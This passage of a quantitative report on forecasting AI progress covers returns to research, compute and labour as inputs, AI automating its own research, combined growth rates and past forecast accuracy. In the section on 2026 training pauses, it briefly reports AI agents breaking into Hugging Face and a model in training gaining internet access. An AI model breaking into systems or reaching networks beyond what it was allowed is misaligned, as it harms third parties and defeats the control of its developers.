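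Only the chess estimate includes a test of whether effort matters. The test supports an effect (p = 0.004), and the equation that includes effort also predicted the last fifth of the data better, which the researchers had left out of the fit. But volunteers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress is partly driving effort.

The SAT estimate has the weakest basis. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual figure for Moore's law with a paper's statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

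Later models often reuse these results. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, sets r for software at 1.25, citing Erdil and colleagues, so this value is not independent evidence that r is above 1. *GATE* also allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in one of the parameters behind the value.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 1 for today's leading AI developers, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. With research effort still tripling, r would be 0.83 if efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and 2.1 if it grew 10-fold. Published estimates include all three efficiency rates.

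When research effort has been tripling every year, holding it at its current level would also slow algorithmic progress quickly. The rate of progress would halve in 11 months if λ is 1, or in 2.3 years if λ is 0.4. For a five-year AI forecast, the assumption about effort can therefore matter more than the choice among similar historical rates.

### How to measure effort

Each common measure of research effort leaves something out.

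| Measure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Staff | Company headcounts include people who do no research |
| Authors of papers | The count depends on where the field's boundary lies, and secret work is missing |
| Patents | Numbers change with the law, and patents are also a product of research |
| Research spending | Higher wages raise spending without adding researchers |
| Computation for experiments | Companies rarely publish it, and a total does not show what the experiments were for |

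How broadly a forecaster defines the field can change r several-fold. New specialties grow quickly because they start small. If efficiency triples each year while the number of specialists also triples, r = 1. If the forecaster instead counts a wider group that grows only 20% a year, r = 6. Some technologies draw on so many fields that no definition works. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues, who say they left out the price of light because they could not construct a series covering research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

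AI research uses both people and computers, so a headcount alone is an incomplete measure of research effort. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) counts people in occupations relevant to AI research and treats computation as capital that those people use. If computation grew faster than staff, a study that leaves it out will understate the growth of effort and overstate r.

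Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting each one's growth by its share of research spending:

g = (staff share × staff growth) + (computation share × computation growth)

This assumes that companies divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on staff is worth as much as the last dollar spent on chips. As a rough example, suppose salaries are a third of spending, staff grows 2.5-fold a year and computation grows 3.3-fold. Then g = 0.33 × 0.92 + 0.67 × 1.19 = 1.10, so effort triples each year. The growth rates match published estimates, but developers do not disclose the spending shares.

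### Labour and computation

If AI systems supply large amounts of research labour, computation for experiments may become the limiting input. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights on labour L and computation C, effort is

S = [½ · L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table gives the increase in effort when labour grows and computation stays fixed.

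| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| Close to 0 | No increase | No increase | No increase |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI research using two models, which give incompatible results. In the baseline model, computation and labour are strong substitutes, so extra researchers could keep speeding up progress. The other assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and it gives a σ of about zero, so extra researchers would achieve little without more chips.

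The disagreement is about whether small experiments are informative enough about large models. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they are, because the biggest algorithmic savings they identified grow with scale. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger models. If computation stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed scale, though nobody knows how many of these there are.

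Whitfill and Wu had little data on wages and research computation, so neither value of σ is reliable. Experiments that randomly gave teams more staff or more chips would provide better evidence but be expensive. It would be cheaper to survey research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, and ask how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

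### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Writing S = c·A turns the research equation into

growth of A = α · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI systems are improving themselves.

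If r = 1.2 and λ = 1, starting from the earlier rate of k = 0.315, the next doubling takes 2.1 years and each one after that takes 11% less time than the last. The equation reaches infinity after 19 years, so it must fail before then. If r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. The interval for r in computer vision, 0.82 to 2.42, includes values that imply progress slows down and values that imply it speeds up.

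AI systems may also leave some tasks to people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research that could then get done, even with unlimited computation:

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the amount of human labour, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another (it must be below 1). With σ = 0.5, automating half of the tasks can raise research capacity at most fourfold. Automating 90% can raise it at most 100-fold. A company that automates most of its research could therefore speed up greatly and still run into a limit set by its remaining human work.

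### Is AI progress sustaining its own acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training computation. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit rise in ln A)

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They take r as 1 and the last number as 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. One more ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 15%.

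They estimate the actual increase from a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview model, in which Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume the gain was close to zero in February 2025 and spread the increase over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product is 0.56, well below 1.

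Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Product |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research inputs | 0.19 |
| Productivity rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four ECI points | 1.13 |

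The 10-fold case is hard to reconcile with the other values. At 6.5 points per unit of ln A, it would add 15 ECI points a year, which is about as fast as the frontier has been rising. That would mean growth in training computation contributed almost nothing. The last row is hypothetical but harder to dismiss, because Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each additional point has been increasing.

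They suspect the fourfold figure is too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Anthropic also reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. In another Anthropic comparison, Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This measures the quality of some decisions, not how much faster the whole company works.

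A calculation based on spending avoids these surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply one ECI point is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more AI workers. If running AI workers makes up half of research spending, a point raises total research effort by 7.5% to 15%. Even using the 30% estimate, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI workers to reach the threshold. No developer publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but if that share started very small, it could still be far below half.

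An acceleration could also be temporary. If a training method has two equally costly steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. AI research agents may do best at problems where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making code run faster. Progress in those areas could speed up while progress on broader abilities does not. Higher revenue could sustain progress by funding more chips and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger economic loop to work more slowly.

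In October 2026, after this calculation, METR assessed Anthropic's rate of progress at about twice that of a year earlier. This does not establish that the acceleration would sustain itself, because k in the research equation also doubles when the growth rate of effort doubles, which a company can achieve by hiring people and buying chips. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic spends each year on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and how fast each is growing.

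## Combining the parts into a forecast and checking it

Growth in effective compute is growth in training computation multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. When combining these rates, a forecaster can easily count one gain twice, or assume that one rate would hold steady while the other collapsed.

### Multiplying the growth factors

There are two ways to break down the computation in a training run:

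training computation = number of chips × speed per chip × training time

training computation = cost of the run × computation per dollar

Epoch AI fitted trends for the first breakdown to the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, their speed 1.41-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give 3.6-fold growth a year, but training computation grew 4.2-fold. The two figures differ because each quantity was missing for different models. Among models with all three quantities on record, their product grew 4.3-fold a year. A forecaster should therefore check that the component rates describe the same models.

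Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip price-performance gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in computation. Some of that agreement is luck, because the 1.49 figure covers only the years since 2023. Using the longer hardware record, in which price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, gives 4.6.

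Suppose training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or k = 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71. If growth in computation falls to twofold a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows sixfold a year.

| Computation, yearly growth | Efficiency, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Growth over three years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
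|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 3,375-fold | 2.6 years |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 216-fold | 3.9 years |
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 33-fold | 5.9 years |

In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in computation, as it eventually would if it depended on experiments that need chips. If computation only doubled each year, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year to keep effective compute growing 15-fold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in computation.

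### How long can fivefold growth last?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch. Training computation can grow twice as fast only if runs last longer or take up a larger share of the world's chips, and neither trend can continue forever.

The limit on training time follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run lasting L years has to start L years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. If hardware and algorithms together improve at rate k, the run's effective compute is proportional to

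L · e^(−kL)

which is largest when L = 1/k. Epoch AI uses yearly gains of 1.35-fold for hardware and threefold for algorithms, so k = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Training times have been growing 1.4-fold a year and would reach that limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that growth, the fivefold rate becomes 3.6-fold.

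The share of chips has more room to increase. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, even counting the chips that served their customers.

### Errors in combining rates

The easiest mistake is to count hardware improvements twice. Training computation measured in FLOP already includes the effect of better chips. Multiplying its fivefold annual growth by another 1.49 for price-performance gives 7.5-fold growth a year, which makes the forecast 3.3 times too high after three years. Training time can also be counted twice, because longer runs cost more and the 3.5-fold growth in training costs already includes their effect.

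To convert growth in spending into growth in computation, it must be multiplied by the improvement in hardware price-performance. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, the computation they buy would grow about 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year, respectively. These rates cover more than training, because both companies also spend heavily on running their models for customers.

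An algorithmic rate measured at one scale can be badly wrong at another. Scher's catch-up rate of 16-fold a year applies to followers repeating an old result, not to the largest training runs. Multiplying it by fivefold annual growth in computation gives 80-fold annual growth in effective compute, which overstates progress at the frontier. Using Patel and Han's 1.57-fold rate for small models would probably understate it.

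The assumed connections between the parts matter as much as the rates. *The structure of technological learning* reports that cost projections for equipment that splits water to produce hydrogen changed materially with assumptions about how experience spreads between designs and regions, even when the learning rate stayed the same. In the AI example, assuming that a slowdown in computation also slows algorithmic progress is enough to reduce forecast growth from 6-fold to 3.2-fold.

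### Correlation and the error band

Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard errors of the two rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. The variance of the combined rate is

s₁² + s₂² + 2·ρ·s₁·s₂

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold for yearly growth in training computation, which makes s₁ about 0.12. Its interval for algorithmic progress, 2- to 6-fold, makes s₂ about 0.33. If the errors in the rates last for three years, the 90% bands around the central forecast of 3,375-fold are:

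| Correlation | Error factor after one year | Error factor after three years | Three-year band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 580- to 19,600-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 450- to 25,500-fold |
| 1 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 350- to 32,200-fold |

Even the widest of these leaves out future shocks.

The errors in the parts can also be negatively correlated. Most estimates of algorithmic progress are the improvement left over after accounting for growth in computation, so overestimating that growth makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too low, and the two errors partly cancel. Future changes in computation and algorithms are more likely to reinforce each other, because a fall in investment would mean smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

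### From effective compute to capability

The least reliable step in the forecast is the one from effective compute to what a model can do. Early forecasters avoided it by picking an amount of computation they thought would be enough for human-level AI and predicting when computers would reach it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes some of these forecasts. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report added algorithmic progress and gave a median of 2050. Even with a good estimate of k, such a forecast will be wrong if the threshold is wrong. If the threshold is too low by a factor of a million, the predicted date is five years too early at 15-fold growth a year, and nearly eight years too early at sixfold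 growth.

A newer approach fits the relationship between effective compute and a capability scale. Cunningham and colleagues use a conversion of 6.5 ECI points per unit of ln A. Applied to all effective compute, this conversion gives 17.6 points a year for 15-fold annual growth. Ho and colleagues measured a slope in the Llama models equivalent to about 3.9 points, which gives 10.5 points a year. Epoch's measured rate of 14 points a year lies between the two. With either slope, a drop from 15-fold to 6-fold annual growth reduces the yearly gain by about a third.

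These conversions may stop holding. The rate of 14 points a year applies to the period since reasoning models appeared, and non-reasoning models have advanced only 6 points a year. A conversion fitted to non-reasoning models would therefore have predicted less than half of the later progress. Epoch AI notes that heavier post-training and more computation per answer arrived at about the same time as reasoning models, and the usual training figures omit most of that.

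A model can also score high on benchmarks and still fall short on useful work. In November 2026, Epoch tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capability index.

### If growth in computation slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computation would do to METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on computation for experiments. If computation for training and for experiments both grow at rate g, then

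growth of horizon = γ · (1 + r) · g

where r is the returns to research and γ is the percentage rise in horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. If γ and r are constant, halving g halves the growth of the horizon. They also tried including human researchers, who would keep contributing during a slowdown in computation, and the drop was about 45% instead of 50%.

To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic axes, the plot of horizon against training computation was close to a straight line, though it flattened somewhat at the top. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had balanced model size and data. This evidence is limited because it covers only two families, the Qwen horizons were inferred from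 other tests, and the Llama measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones.

They estimate γ to be 0.454, so a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. With that value, the three rows of the first table give horizon doubling times of about 7, 10 and 16 months.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which computation grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the original trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Milestones that fall later on the original trend are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. If γ declines as computation grows, as the flattening may indicate, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

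Progress is already ahead of these dates. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of 110 days would bring horizons to a working month in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. With γ at 0.454, that doubling time would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year, so either γ has risen or something outside the model has sped up progress. The paper also assumes that AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips, which excludes the feedback that would most weaken its conclusion. Its most durable result is the proportional one, that if computation drives both training and research, slower growth in compute slows progress by more than its direct effect on training.

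Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that such a slowdown is likely because each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. On this reasoning, the first trillion-dollar cluster would be delayed from about 2030 to 2035.

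The argument for a slowdown started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but Epoch's later figure of threefold growth in spending shows no sign of one so far. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that all the main trends could feasibly continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons the trends might break.

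### How earlier forecasts did

The most direct comparison of models and experts comes from energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts for six technologies, made in various past years, against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from structured interviews with experts, others from versions of Moore's law and Wright's law. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

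CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* also reports that the models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies. But costs fell faster than both groups of forecasts predicted for five of the six, probably because government policy and market changes sped up the whole sector. The comparison covers ten years at most, and because the six technologies respond to the same policies, they provide far fewer than six independent tests.

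Experts often give forecast ranges that are too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes many expert forecasts as seriously overconfident. Experts may do better when asked about a technology's design rather than for a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a design was and how much it needed customizing, then used the answers to choose a learning rate from similar technologies. When they checked this method against three energy technologies, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

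The record of AI forecasts is short and mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the median expert in its surveys is probably underestimating AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a separate survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on test scores but too low on revenue. Forecasts for individual tests still erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best result was 81%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasts were too low by a larger margin, partly because forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores.

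The AI Futures Project also graded *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. Overall progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later grading raised that figure to about 75%. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take 37 months at the first rate and 32 at the second. Progress varied widely between measures. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found OpenAI's annualized revenue slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months behind the scenario.

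*AI 2027* predicted acceleration beyond the existing trend, so a grade below 100% does not mean that trend extrapolation failed. The experts' underestimate also does not show that any particular trend line is right. The energy study is better evidence for simple models because it tested both methods on the same technologies and dates. AI has no comparable test of the whole chain from spending to capability.

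### Pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI deliberately interrupted its work several times in 2026, which gives forecasters a small test of how to treat such breaks. It paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. In September, a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 1 October as the restart date. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

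If progress stops for d years and then resumes at the old rate, the trend becomes

ln q(t) = ln q(0) + k · (t − d)

If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, an 11-day pause leaves it 7% lower than it would have been. Adding the two weeks in summer brings the loss to 15%. METR's usual measurement error is a factor of two, so nobody could detect either effect in the data. The true loss may be smaller, because researchers can keep working while training is stopped. But the September pause also stopped the company's internal use of its frontier models, which probably slowed some research.

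A lasting change in how companies train models could matter more than the 11-day pause. OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and intends to keep it blocked until it has adequate safeguards. If blocking access lowered k by 10%, then after 110 days the cumulative loss would exceed the loss from the pause. It is unknown whether blocking access has lowered k.

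When a company shelves a model, its public releases show a gap even if capability keeps rising internally. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor. A chart by release date therefore shows no new Astra model for about eleven weeks and then a jump. A forecaster who fitted k during the gap would have seen a slowdown that may only have reflected the delayed release.

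OpenAI's new model improved on GPT-6 Astra despite the pauses. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that it scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra, while the cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. One comparison on one index can't show how much larger the gain would have been without the pauses. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, so OpenAI was not leading on that index. A pause at one company slows the frontier only if that company would otherwise have led. A pause across the industry would need its own term in the forecast, with an assumed start, length and rate of recovery.

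### A checklist for judging a forecast

1. **Measure.** Look for a named quantity, a fixed standard of quality and a source that will still publish the figure on the forecast date. "AI will be twice as capable" has no agreed way to be scored.
2. **Driver.** Check whether the forecast depends on time, production or computation. Then halve the growth of production or computation. If the answer doesn't move, the forecast cannot say anything about a slowdown.
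3. **Start date.** Move the start of the data a year or two in each direction. A large change in k belongs in the published range.
4. **Band.** The range should cover uncertainty in the fitted rate, future shocks and links between the parts.
5. **Hindcast.** Ask how the same procedure would have done from earlier dates, using only what forecasters knew then. That includes their forecasts of spending, not the spending that later occurred.
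6. **Effort and spending.** Find the assumed growth in staff, chips and money, and work out what it implies by the final year. Fivefold growth for five years means a training run 3,125 times as large.
7. **Refuting observation.** The forecaster should name a result and a date that would count against the forecast. For example, Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even fourfold growth a year, the bottom of Epoch's interval, would bring the record to 8 × 10²⁷ by July 2027. A smaller record would count against continued growth at that pace, provided that somebody outside the companies can still estimate it.
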